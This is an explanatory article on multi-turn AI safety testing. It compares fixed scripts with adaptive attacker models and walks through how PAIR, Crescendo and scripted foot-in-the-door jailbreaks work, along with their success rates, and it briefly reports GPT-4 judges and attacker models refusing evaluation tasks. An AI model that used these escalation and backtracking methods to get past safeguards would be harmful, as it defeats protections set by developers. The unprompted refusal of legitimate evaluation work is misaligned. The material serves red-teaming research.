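# Fixed multi-turn scripts and adaptive attacker models in AI safety testing

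## What the two kinds of test are

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, to refuse certain requests, such as help with a weapon or a fraud. Researchers call it a jailbreak when a user gets the model to comply anyway. The simplest safety test sends one harmful request and checks the reply. But a chat model receives the whole conversation so far each time it replies, and a request it would refuse as an opening message may succeed after several innocuous exchanges. A multi-turn test therefore runs a conversation. The tester can write all the user's messages beforehand, or have a second language model write each one after the previous reply. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, a documentation page for the testing toolkit PyRIT, lists both kinds. The second kind requires an extra model and more requests than the first, which needs only the system under test.

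### The parts of a test

The target is the model or system under test. A goal is one harmful behaviour that the test is meant to elicit. A judge (a person, a rule such as a keyword search, or another model) decides whether a reply counts as a failure of the target. An attacker model is a language model that writes the messages to the target. A turn is one message to the target and its reply. An attempt is one complete try at a goal, starting from a fresh conversation, and can take many turns.

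The budget is everything the tester allows the attacker per goal. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a framework for comparing multi-turn attacks, caps the turns, retries, sampled strategies and total exchanges with the target. The total needs its own cap because a retried message uses up an exchange without lengthening the conversation, so a five-turn transcript may have taken ten calls to the target.

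With their notation the difference between the two tests fits in a few lines. Let x be the goal, M the target, q(t) the message at turn t, and H(t−1) the history of all messages and replies before that turn. In both tests the target replies to the message in the light of the history:

r(t) = M( q(t) | H(t−1) )

and the new message and reply then join the history. The tests differ in where q(t) comes from. For a fixed script, a generator G, human or machine, produces the whole sequence before the first message goes out:

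( q(1), …, q(T) ) ~ G( x )

For an adaptive attack the generator runs again at every turn, with the history as an input:

q(t) ~ G( x, H(t−1) )

The sign ~ means "drawn from" and is used because a language model may well produce different messages from the same input. Many attacks also feed the judge's earlier verdicts into G.

This definition doesn't depend on who wrote the script. Scripts written by a language model are fixed as long as the model never sees the target's replies. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls such test cases static because they come from the same distribution whatever the target. Huang's group and Zhang and Wei's group use "offline" differently, however. Zhang and Wei's group call a message "offline" if the attacker planned it before the conversation. Huang's group use "offline interaction" for, among other things,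 a model that writes each message from the target's earlier replies, which is an adaptive attacker in the sense above. They keep "online" for methods that train the attacker on the target's response to the same message the attacker is writing.

### From a written transcript to a live attacker

There is a range of designs between the two formulas, and one harmless example can illustrate them all. One behaviour that Huang and colleagues try to elicit is a false confession, where the target says it made a mistake although its earlier answer was right. Suppose the target is asked how many months have 31 days and correctly answers seven. The goal is then to make it take that answer back.

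The most rigid design fixes both sides of the conversation. The target receives a finished transcript in which a user asks the question, an "assistant" answers seven and the user objects. The target writes only the final reply. This is easy to repeat, but the target has to defend an answer it never gave. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark for how models call software functions during a conversation, supplies reference replies as context in this way, and acknowledges that a model can pick up their style and score too well on later turns. In a safety test, the supplied replies could presumably raise or lower the score, since a transcript of a wavering assistant encourages the target to waver too. PyRIT can produce such transcripts automatically. According to Microsoft, one model plays both the attacker and a simulated target, and the tester then gives the conversation to the real target. Whether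 this still counts as a multi-turn test is debatable. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 multi-turn attack methods, requires at least two messages with two replies from the target itself (or several coordinated conversations) and excludes single prompts that contain an invented dialogue.

In a fixed script proper, the user's messages are written in advance and the target writes its own replies. The script might ask the question, then say "Are you sure? I count six," then ask for a corrected answer. Every target gets the same messages. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, not how they handle attacks, contains six three-turn scenarios of this type, with user messages identical across all models and conditions. The weakness of a fixed script is that later messages may not fit the target's replies. If the target answers "six" at the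 start, the second message agrees with it, and the target has no correct answer to retract. If the target asks which months the user counted, the third message doesn't answer.

A script with branches fixes some of this. Its author writes one follow-up for the answer seven, another for any other number and a third for a question in return. All the messages are written before the test, but the reply determines which one is sent, so G is a lookup table with the history as its input. Formally this is already adaptive, although it involves no attacker model. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), a study of why models do worse when they receive a task piecemeal, uses a looser hybrid. A simulated user holds the pieces of a complete instruction and picks and rephrases the next piece according to the state of the conversation, so the content is fixed but its order and wording are not. The researchers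 then take the finished conversations, alter the assistant replies and run the same user messages again, which turns a reactive conversation into a fixed script. This isolates the influence of the target's own earlier words, but it leaves out whatever the user would have said differently in response to the altered replies.

In a partly adaptive test, the attacker model plans all its messages in advance but may revise them. If the target replies to the second message with a firm "seven, and here they are", the attacker model rewords the objection and sends it again. It may also backtrack, which means deleting the failed message and its reply from the target's history and sending the new wording in their place. Three of the five published attacks that Zhang and colleagues analyze (Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door) use a planned sequence with revisions of this general kind.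 Li and colleagues note that a planned sequence without revisions is simple and reproducible but unlikely to recover once the target resists.

At the far end, the tester prepares only the goal and some general instructions. The attacker model reads the target's list of seven months and replies that August surely has 30 days. A fixed script could have challenged August only if its author had guessed that the target would volunteer a list. Crescendo, an attack that starts innocently and escalates step by step, belongs here, as does X-Teaming, which divides the work among several models. Testers don't have to score conversations that are written live. *PresenceBench* also ran six scenarios with a simulated user who answered the assistant freely, and kept the measures of how those conversations unfolded as diagnostics, outside the benchmark results.

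### Adapting within a conversation and across attempts

"Adaptive" has a second meaning, and the literature does not always distinguish the two. In the examples so far, the attacker adapts within one conversation, and the target sees the same history as the attacker. An attacker can also adapt across attempts. It sends a message, reads the reply, and starts a new conversation with a revised message, so the target has no record of the failed attempt. PAIR, an automated method that refines a single prompt using the target's feedback, adapts in this second way.

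Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark around it. The attacker model gets up to 15 rounds to make a target break a rule in an office-like task, for instance by planting text in a document the target has to process. The attacker keeps its earlier inputs, the target's responses and the scores, while the target receives each round as a new request. In the terms used above, each round is a one-turn attempt.

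In a side experiment on three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues kept the attacker's instructions the same and changed only the target's memory. The attacker won 31 of 54 contests against a target that started fresh each time and 17 of 54 against one that retained the earlier rounds. When they rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a continuing dialogue, it won 8. The samples are small and cover selected tasks with a single attacker model, so the exact gap deserves little weight. Its direction is still informative because it runs against the common view that long conversations wear a target down. A target that can see a string of failed manipulations in its history has evidence that it is being manipulated.

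A test can adapt within a conversation, between conversations, both or neither. ActorBreaker revises messages within a conversation and, if the last turn fails, starts over from a different angle. A fixed script can be sent unchanged in fifty fresh conversations, and the replies will still vary because chat models normally choose their words partly at random. The K in a figure such as "success at K" can therefore count either attempts or turns. In the work of Jain and colleagues, "ASR@15" allows 15 fresh tries. In *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions with a live model in the user's role, "ASR@K" refers to conversations K turns long.

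### One try and many tries

The attack success rate, the ASR of those labels, is the usual score. The name suggests a share of attacks, but as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out, it normally gives the share of goals that the attacker reached, and studies differ on what reaching a goal takes. The single-try rate allows each goal one attempt. The at-least-once rate counts a goal as reached if any of K attempts succeeds. (A stricter third option, which *The Great Pretender* (2026) develops, counts a goal only if every attempt succeeds. An attack that works nine times in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, and will succeed all ten times only about 35% of the time.)

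How far apart the first two rates lie follows from a short calculation. Let p be the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If attempts are independent and p stays the same, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and so

P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p = 2%, the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, even though the attack itself does not improve. The chance is 2% for one attempt, about 18% for ten (1 − 0.98^10), and about 64% for fifty. It passes 50% at the 35th attempt.

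*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect without any attacker. The researchers sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023. With one reply per request, their strictest judge found no failures. With 100 replies per request, it found at least one failure on half of the requests, though the researchers, reading the replies informally, put the figure nearer 42%.

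The formula is exact for one goal when its assumptions hold, and one of them is that the attempts differ. In the experiments for *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks by mass repetition, one set of supposedly separate attempts was a single attempt copied many times. The researchers had to set the target's temperature, which controls the randomness of its wording, to 1.0 and rerun everything. Sending a fixed script fifty times to a target with no randomness likewise counts as only one attempt.

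Goals also differ in difficulty, and any spread in p pulls the at-least-once rate below what the formula gives for the average. If every goal in a set has p = 2%, fifty attempts reach 64% of them. If instead one goal in fifty succeeds every time and the rest never do, the average is still 2%, but fifty attempts reach only 2% of the goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets p vary from goal to goal and models the spread as a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Chouldechova and colleagues observed the effect of this spread when they varied the settings that control randomness in two Llama 2 models. The single-try rate stayed near 20% across most settings, while the rate over 49 tries rose with temperature, because more goals had moved from practically impossible to unlikely.

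Published figures can differ widely from the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model processes. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If p were 4.7% throughout, the formula would predict about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The most likely explanation is that some cases resist nearly every attack.

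An attacker that learns pushes the other way. For a single goal, the version that holds without any assumption of independence is

1 − (1 − p(1)) × (1 − p(2)) × … × (1 − p(K))

where p(k) is the chance that attempt k succeeds given that all the earlier ones failed. If the attacker gains two percentage points with each failure, from 2% on the first attempt to 20% on the tenth, ten attempts succeed 69% of the time instead of 18%. Nguyen and colleagues warn for this reason that the simple formula need not describe adaptive attacks. Nor does it apply to the turns of one conversation, since each turn builds on the last. And a judge that errs now and then gets K chances to err.

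Defenders of fixed scripts hold that a test can compare two targets, or two versions of one target, only if both receive the same messages. Defenders of adaptive attackers answer that a fixed script misses failures a persistent user would find, because it cannot react to replies, and that it soon becomes too easy for newer models. Much of the dispute is empirical and concerns how much of an adaptive attacker's success comes from reading the replies and how much from having more tries.

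## How PAIR and Crescendo work and what they found

Two early adaptive attacks are PAIR (2023), which adapts across attempts, and Crescendo (2024), which adapts within a conversation. Their original targets, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2, are long out of date, so the success rates below are historical, but the procedures are still in use. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) run PAIR as one of three jailbreak tests in a suite they have applied to more than 120 models. In a re-implementation by Zhang and colleagues, Crescendo achieved 79% of its goals on GPT-4o and 25% on GPT-5.

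### PAIR

Before Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), testers could have people write jailbreaks, which took time and ingenuity, or use an algorithm to search for strings of characters that would make the target model comply. GCG, the leading search algorithm at the time, needs access to the target's internals and produces strings that make no sense to a reader. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which uses a language model to write the jailbreaks.

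The tester first gives the attacker model a goal, an explanation of the task and some examples. The attacker model writes a prompt, which the target receives as the first message of a new conversation. A judge scores the prompt and reply together as 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. If the score is 1, the search stops. Otherwise, the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker model's record, and the attacker model writes a few sentences on how the target responded and what to change, followed by a new prompt.

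With x for the goal, A for the attacker model, M for the target and C(k−1) for the record of the first k−1 tries, the k-th try looks like this:

q(k) ~ A( x, C(k−1) )

r(k) ~ M( q(k) )

The record C appears only in the first line. Chao and colleagues write that the target answers "without context or history". PAIR is therefore adaptive but not multi-turn, and they list multi-turn conversations among the extensions for future work.

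A stream is a chain of such tries, and its maximum length, K, is the depth. PAIR runs N streams in parallel, each with its own record. Chao and colleagues used 30 streams of depth 3 for each goal, so the target received at most 90 prompts per goal. They set the target's temperature to 0, so the variety came from the attacker model, which ran at temperature 1.

Their main test used the 100 harmful behaviours of JailbreakBench, a public collection in ten categories, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker.

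| Target | Goals reached, of 100 | Average prompts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88 | 10.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 73 | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51 | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4 | 56.0 |
| Claude-1 | 3 | 13.7 |
| Claude-2 | 0 | – |

The last column leaves out the failures, which used up the whole budget. The middle column counts a goal as reached if at least one of up to 90 prompts succeeded. This matters when comparing PAIR with the human-written jailbreaks in the same study. Chao and colleagues took ten popular templates from a website, each a fixed text with a slot for the goal. On average, a template succeeded on 56% of the goals with Vicuna, 17% with Gemini and 3% with GPT-4, but each template had only one try per goal. The share of goals that at least one of the ten templates reached would be a fairer comparison with PAIR.

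A target that PAIR rarely breaks may still be vulnerable to another attack. On 50 goals from the older AdvBench collection, PAIR succeeded against Llama 2 on 10% and GCG on 54%.

The judge was Llama Guard, an open safety classifier. Chao and colleagues had three people label 100 prompts and replies, about half of them real jailbreaks, and compared six candidate judges with the majority label. Llama Guard agreed with the majority on 76%, wrongly flagging 7% of the harmless cases and missing 47% of the jailbreaks. GPT-4 agreed more often (88%) but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless cases, and they preferred missed jailbreaks to false alarms. These errors affect a search differently from a single test. If the judge misses a success, the search continues and may find another. A false alarm ends the search and the goal counts as reached, and there are up to 90 opportunities for one to occur.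 It is hard to tell from the error rates alone whether the 48% for GPT-4 is too low or too high.

It is unclear how much PAIR gained from reading the target's replies. Chao and colleagues write that the method "critically relies" on the exchange between attacker and target. But when they let Mixtral attack Vicuna in streams up to twelve prompts deep, it succeeded most often on the first or second prompt, with diminishing returns after that. At depths beyond 50, performance fell because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. They therefore chose to run many short streams.

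The attacker model writes the first prompt of a stream before it has seen any reply, so a success on that prompt does not depend on feedback. The same model could have written the prompt in advance as part of a list. By the second prompt, the attacker has seen one reply. However, the test covers only Vicuna, the easiest of the seven targets, and refinement may well matter more where the first prompt usually fails.

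The other ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system to see what it contributes) are relevant to whether seeing replies helps the attacker model, but they don't settle it. When Chao and colleagues took the examples out of the attacker model's instructions, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 93% to 76%. When they dropped the request to reflect on the last reply before writing the next prompt, it fell to 87%, but the replies stayed in the record. A direct test would have used a version of PAIR that never shows the attacker model a reply. The main results also report 88% for apparently the same settings that gave 93% here, so the six-point drop from removing reflection is only slightly larger than the difference between two runs.

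The choice of attacker model made a larger difference. Against Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 88% of the goals with Mixtral as the attacker, 78% with Vicuna and 69% with GPT-3.5. Chao and colleagues suspect that safety training made GPT-3.5 worse at writing attacks, and that they could control the output format of open models more easily.

### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, described an attack that requires several turns. The user starts with a general question on a subject near the goal, then asks for more about something in the reply. Further messages move closer in small steps, with the user barely mentioning the goal, until the target writes what it would have refused to write at the start.

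As a harmless example, suppose a company has told its chat assistant not to write limericks. A user asks how comic verse developed in English. The reply mentions several forms, including the limerick, and the user asks for the history of that one. Then the user asks for an example about a cat. The last message need not contain the word "limerick", because earlier messages already contain it. If the first reply had covered only clerihews and nonsense songs, the user would have needed a different second question.

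Russinovich and colleagues first ran Crescendo by hand. They tried ten harmful tasks on seven chat systems and models, with at most four attempts per task, and succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of the successes, an output filter blocked the finished text, so they confirmed the result on a version without the filter. When the target refused, they usually backtracked by editing the message, or started a new chat if the interface had no edit function. These results show that skilled people could make the attack work, but they don't give a success rate, because carefully choosing each message by hand over several tries is not a repeatable procedure.

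For that they wrote a program, Crescendomation, which used GPT-4 as the attacker model and for all the judges. One run goes as follows.

1. The attacker model receives the goal, examples of earlier successful conversations, its own record and the target's latest reply. It writes the next question and a short summary of that reply.
2. The question joins the target's history, and the target answers.
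3. A refusal judge checks whether the target declined or a content filter stepped in. If so, the program backtracks, and the question stays only in the attacker model's record, marked as refused. It can do this up to ten times.
4. If the target did not refuse, the reply stays in its history. A judge decides whether the reply achieves the goal, gives a score from 0 to 100 and explains the decision. A second judge checks the explanation.
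5. The verdict, the score and the summary go into the attacker model's record, and the next round begins.

The program makes ten independent runs per goal, each starting with empty histories and lasting up to ten rounds. In the published pseudocode, a refused question uses up one of the ten rounds. However, Russinovich and colleagues also ran the program with ten rounds and twenty backtracks, which would make little sense if refusals counted as rounds.

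The second judge is there because GPT-4 sometimes acknowledged that a reply fulfilled the task but declined to call it a success, saying this would be unsafe. The second judge reduced these errors but introduced a smaller number of its own. Russinovich and colleagues also read the highest-scoring replies themselves.

In Crescendo, unlike in PAIR, the target has a conversation history, but it omits the refusals that the attacker model's history includes. Given what Jain and colleagues found about targets whose history includes earlier failed manipulations, this omission may be a considerable advantage to the attacker, and the backtracking ablation is consistent with this. Russinovich and colleagues ran 15 tasks against GPT-4 with zero, five and ten backtracks allowed. One political misinformation task succeeded in every run even with no backtracks, while a hate-speech task was difficult without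 them. Doubling the rounds to twenty only partly made up for the missing backtracks.

Across five models and the same 15 tasks, the quickest of ten runs succeeded within three turns for 62 of the 75 model-task combinations. In 13 of those 62, the judge recorded a success on the first turn. For one task on Claude 3, even the quickest run took ten turns. Three combinations never succeeded, two of them on Llama 2.

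Crescendomation succeeded against GPT-4 on 91 of 100 tasks from HarmBench, another public collection, at least once in ten runs. Russinovich and colleagues then completed the other nine by hand. The automated rates therefore measure one program with one attacker model, and a low rate may reflect the limits of that program. When GPT-4 was the attacker, it sometimes refused to write the questions.

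They also tested two defences that wrap every user message in a reminder to behave responsibly. Crescendomation wrote its questions live as it attacked the defended target. The attack's success rate fell on the harder tasks but hardly changed on several easy ones, and larger budgets improved its results again. In a later article, *Crescendo*, Russinovich and Salem (2025) note that the attack does not work on a system that keeps no conversation history.

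### What the earlier turns contribute

Russinovich and colleagues tested their explanation of the attack by leaving turns out of a short conversation that had successfully produced a paragraph containing a particular swear word. The first message asks for background on swearing in general. The second asks for background on that word, which it names in a polite form. The third asks for a paragraph and refers to the word only with a pronoun. A reworded version of the third message names the word again.

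The researchers targeted Llama-2 70B, an open model whose word probabilities anyone can read. It tended to begin refusals with "I" and compliant answers with "Sure", so they used the probability of "Sure" to measure compliance.

| Messages in the conversation | Compliance with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, second | 99.99% |
| Second, third | 17.3% |
| First, second, third | 99.9% |
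| First, second, third reworded | under 1% |

Without the first message, but with the second message and its answer still in place, compliance with the third drops from 99.9% to 17.3%. Naming the word instead of referring back to it reduces compliance to almost zero. Russinovich and colleagues conclude that the attack works better when it uses text the target has produced.

The experiment leaves little doubt that the target's compliance in this conversation depended on the earlier turns. It provides much less evidence about whether an attacker must read the replies, because the three messages were a fixed script, written before the measurement, and they worked almost every time when sent in order. An author can use "it" in a later message without having seen the reply, as long as the conversation reliably produces something for "it" to refer to.

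The reworded message also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the target's own text. The user's second message already names the word, so the pronoun would have something to refer to even without the target's reply. Rewording also adds a term to the final request that safety training may have taught the model to refuse regardless of context. The figures come from one mild task and one model, and cover only the first word of the answer.

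A follow-up experiment on the same conversation gives better evidence about the effect of the replies. Russinovich and colleagues kept the user's messages as they were and supplied only the first sentence of the reply before the last request, then the first two, and so on. The probability of compliance rose as they added sentences, though a sentence reminding the reader that the word is controversial interrupted the rise. The probability still reached 100% when they removed the most influential sentence. So the content of a reply can change how the target treats an identical next message. Two targets that receive the same script may answer the second message equally willingly but respond differently to the third because only one included a caution in its answer. An attacker that reads replies could notice the caution and ask for something else before sending the third message.

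In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich, Salem and colleagues at Microsoft examined the internal states of Llama-3-8B and a version hardened with a method called circuit breakers. This method retrains a model so that its internal states are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text. Its developers had used it to reduce the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated Crescendo still succeeded in 54% of attempts on the hardened model, compared with 64% on the original.

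As a language model processes text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into long lists of numbers. Bullwinkel and colleagues used these numbers from thousands of single exchanges to train a small classifier to tell harmful replies from benign ones. It was right more than 99% of the time on exchanges it had not seen. They then took five Crescendo conversations they had conducted by hand, because the automated judges had not always matched their definition of success. They kept the final, harmful reply the same and varied how many of the preceding turns the model received with it.

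The classifier marked a smaller share of the reply as harmful when more turns came before it. In four of the five conversations, the share dropped most steeply when Bullwinkel and colleagues added just one earlier turn. When they replaced the conversation with the direct request, the classifier rated the same reply as much more harmful. They suggest that Crescendo may work because no single message contains much that is harmful, so the model's internal state stays in the region it associates with ordinary requests, even while it writes the harmful answer.

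The researchers tested the role of the model's replies in two ways. First, they pasted the whole conversation, including the model's answers, into a single user message. The results were nearly identical, and the pasted version generally still worked as an attack. Apparently it matters little whether the earlier answers are presented as the model's own. Second, they blocked the final reply from drawing on the model's earlier answers. In some conversations the harmful share went up, which means the answers had been helping the attack. In others it barely changed, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that those attacks relied mostly on the user's messages.

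This somewhat weakens the claim that the target's own words lead it to comply. The text in the conversation matters, but who wrote it seems not to, and part of the effect may come from messages that a tester could write beforehand. The evidence is thin, however, because it covers only five conversations and two versions of one small model. The classifier was also trained on single exchanges, so it may respond to some other difference between a single exchange and a long conversation. It also mostly measures how the model represents an existing reply, not whether the model would write that reply. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) reports a similar result for a different attack on Llama-3-8B. An internal signal associated with refusal fell from 2.35 under the direct request to 0.13 after one turn and to about zero after three.

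### PAIR and Crescendo on the same tasks

Russinovich and colleagues compared Crescendomation with four other attacks on the 50 AdvBench goals that Chao and colleagues had used. The four were PAIR; Chain of Attack; the Many-Shot Jailbreak, which fills one very long prompt with invented exchanges; and the Contextual Interaction Attack, which has a model write a series of questions before the target sees any of them. The researchers used GPT-4 as the attacker model for every attack that needed one, and the same judges for all attacks. They ran every attack except Chain of Attack ten times.

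| Attack | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, at least once | Gemini-Pro, average | Gemini-Pro, at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-Shot Jailbreak | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 42.4% | 92% |
| Chain of Attack | 22.0% | 22% | 24.0% | 24% |

The average is the share of all runs that succeeded. Chain of Attack's two figures are the same because the researchers used its built-in parallel search and did not repeat the attack, so its at-least-once rate isn't comparable with the others.

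On GPT-4, Crescendo's average success rate is 16 points higher than PAIR's, and its at-least-once success rate is 22 points higher. On Gemini-Pro, Crescendo leads by 50 points on the average rate but by only 20 on the at-least-once rate. Among the five attacks on GPT-4, PAIR ranks second by the average rate and fourth by the at-least-once rate.

The spread of successes across goals explains this. If PAIR had a 40% chance on every goal, ten runs would reach 1 − 0.6^10, or 99% of them. On GPT-4 it reached 38 of the 50 goals and failed all ten times on the other twelve, while Crescendo failed all ten times on only one. On the goals each attack reached at least once, PAIR succeeded in about 53% of its runs (40.0 divided by 0.76) and Crescendo in about 57%. So the two attacks were almost equally reliable on GPT-4 where they worked, but Crescendo worked on eleven more goals. On Gemini-Pro, the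 same calculation gives PAIR 41% and Crescendo 83%. Much of that difference disappears when counting goals reached within ten runs, because one success is enough to count a goal as reached and Crescendo cannot go above 100%.

The abstract of the Crescendo paper reports an advantage of "29-61%" on GPT-4. These figures match the table only if one divides the gap between Crescendo and each other attack by Crescendo's own rate. Crescendo's rate of 56.2% is 16.2 percentage points higher than PAIR's, and that gap is 29% of Crescendo's rate but a 40% increase over PAIR's.

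PAIR may have done worse in this comparison than it could have. When Chao and colleagues tested it on these 50 goals with Vicuna as the attacker model, it reached a 62% success rate on GPT-4 with a single search per goal. Russinovich and colleagues ran PAIR ten times, and each run was a separate search, so the comparable figure is their 40% average. The two studies may have used different judges and versions of GPT-4. But using GPT-4 as the attacker model for every attack could also have put PAIR at a disadvantage. PAIR asks its attacker model for openly manipulative prompts, while Crescendo asks for innocuous questions, and Chao and colleagues got their worst results when the attacker was the safety-trained GPT-3.5.

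One cannot attribute the gap between PAIR and Crescendo to the conversation alone, because the two programs also differ in their instructions, their use of feedback and the number of prompts in a run. Comparing Crescendo with the Contextual Interaction Attack, a fixed script written by a model, is more relevant to the choice between scripts and live attackers. With ten runs, the script reached 82% of goals on GPT-4 and 92% on Gemini-Pro, compared with 76% and 80% for PAIR. Crescendo scored 16 percentage points higher than the script on GPT-4 and 8 points higher on Gemini-Pro, with the help of questions written during the conversation, backtracking and a judge's score after every accepted reply.

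## The case for fixed scripts

The case for fixed scripts does not depend on their beating a live attacker such as Crescendo. It is mainly about comparing targets, or versions of one target, on identical messages. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, write the score of a target M on a set B as

ASR(M; B) = (1/|B|) × Σ J( g, M(p) )

where each item in B pairs a goal g with the messages p, and the judge J returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Only M changes from one target to the next, so apart from chance, a difference in score is a difference between targets. With an adaptive attacker, p depends on M as well. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues object that such tests send different prompts to different models under unequal computing budgets, and that small changes to the setup can shift the success rate considerably. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of safety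 evaluation, declines to compare published multi-turn success rates because the studies differ in goals, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. A shared set of scripts would at least fix the goals, the number of turns and the stopping point.

Giving models the same scripts also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose an old version of a model fails on 60 of 500 scripts and a new version fails on 75. If the two versions had received different scripts, chance would produce a gap this large about 16% of the time. With the same scripts, the tester can focus on the ones where the versions disagree. If the new version fails on 20 scripts that the old one passed, and passes 5 that the old one failed, chance would produce a split this uneven about 0.4% of the time. A tester can also pair an adaptive attacker's results by goal, but the attacker's random wording adds disagreements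 unrelated to the versions being tested.

The Crescendo experiments showed that a target's own replies can change how it treats an identical next message. Defenders of fixed scripts can answer that this effect is part of what the test measures. But a target deserves less credit if its reply merely made the next scripted message irrelevant, and the score doesn't show when that has happened.

Outsiders can also audit a fixed set before anyone runs it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiBreak*, checked four existing multi-turn sets for near-duplicate goals and found that at most 76% of the goals in any set were distinct. A fixed set also removes the risk that the attacker model will refuse mid-test. Song's group found that safety-trained models often refused to write attacks or drifted from the goal. Scripts from a model that was only prompted succeeded against Mistral-7B 2% of the time,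 and fine-tuning that model raised this to 25%. In a live test, such refusals would make the target look safer, but whoever builds a fixed set can discard them beforehand.

### Where the scripts come from

The scripts can come from people, a template or a trained model. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) used experienced red-teamers, people who attack models to find their weaknesses. The red-teamers worked through a chat window on 240 goals from HarmBench, against four hardened versions of Llama-3-8B. The first red-teamer had 30 minutes per goal. A second started from scratch if the result was only a partial success, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected a claimed success. GPT-4o had to confirm every success the reviewers approved. Li, Han and colleagues compared the results with those of six automated single-turn attacks.

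| Defence | Human attackers | Best automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (circuit breakers) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DeRTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| Cygnet | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

Li, Han and colleagues report in their abstract that human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had single-digit rates under automated single-turn attacks. This is true of LAT and Cygnet, although the automated figures for Cygnet come from its developers' own paper, and Li, Han and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the human rate. It is not true of RR, where the human rate was only 51.7%, or of DeRTA, which was already weak in Li, Han and colleagues' own automated tests.

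The human rates measure live attacks, not fixed scripts. The red-teamers read every reply, could change the target's temperature, and in some cases had a colleague make a fresh attempt if theirs failed. The researchers later saved the successful conversations as a dataset of scripts, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ). It contains 2,912 prompts in 537 attacks, each with a label for its main tactic and the red-teamer's comments, which makes it unusually easy to inspect. The researchers deleted the models' replies and, on legal advice, many attacks concerning biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The rates in the table imply about 685 successes, so the public set lacks well over a hundred of them.

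A tester who sends MHJ to a new model is replaying attacks that people tailored to other targets. The red-teamers' comments suggest that this tailoring was close. One had relied on a trick against Cygnet and found LAT almost invulnerable to it. Another said they had to avoid certain trigger words with RR, because a single one could turn the rest of the conversation into gibberish.

Human attacks are expensive to collect, and Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025), in *Automating Deception*, replaced the people with GPT-5 and two templates. Their scripts follow the foot-in-the-door principle from psychology, in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a larger one. GPT-5 listed 1,000 topics involving illegal activities and 500 involving offensive content. Each topic filled the gaps in a five-message template that opens innocently and ends with the harmful request. The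 researchers sent every script to seven targets twice, first as a full conversation and then with only the last message. These are the results for illegal activities:

| Target | Last message only | All five messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.7% | 33.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% |
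| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% |

Fixed scripts suit this kind of experiment. The last message is the same in both columns, so the earlier turns must account for the jump on GPT-4o Mini. With 1,000 scripts, the margin of error on its 33.5% is only about three points either way.

However, that margin applies only to new topics in the same template, not to other attacks. Because Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never failed, Kumarappan and Mujoo suggest that it has a deeply integrated safety architecture. But the scripts in MultiBreak succeeded against its smaller relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, about 68% to 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The models are different and Song's group selected their scripts for success, but the contrast is large enough to cast doubt on a conclusion about architecture drawn from two templates.

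The offensive-content results are harder to interpret. The judge followed instructions to count any reply with quotation marks or double asterisks as a success unless it was a plain refusal, and chat models routinely use double asterisks for bold type. With this judge, the last message alone succeeded on GPT-4o Mini 88% of the time. Human raters agreed with the judge on 98% of a sample, but they used the same rubric. Kumarappan and Mujoo acknowledge that the rule could inflate the success rates, but report that their manual review found no material effect on the overall trends.

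### What selection does to a score

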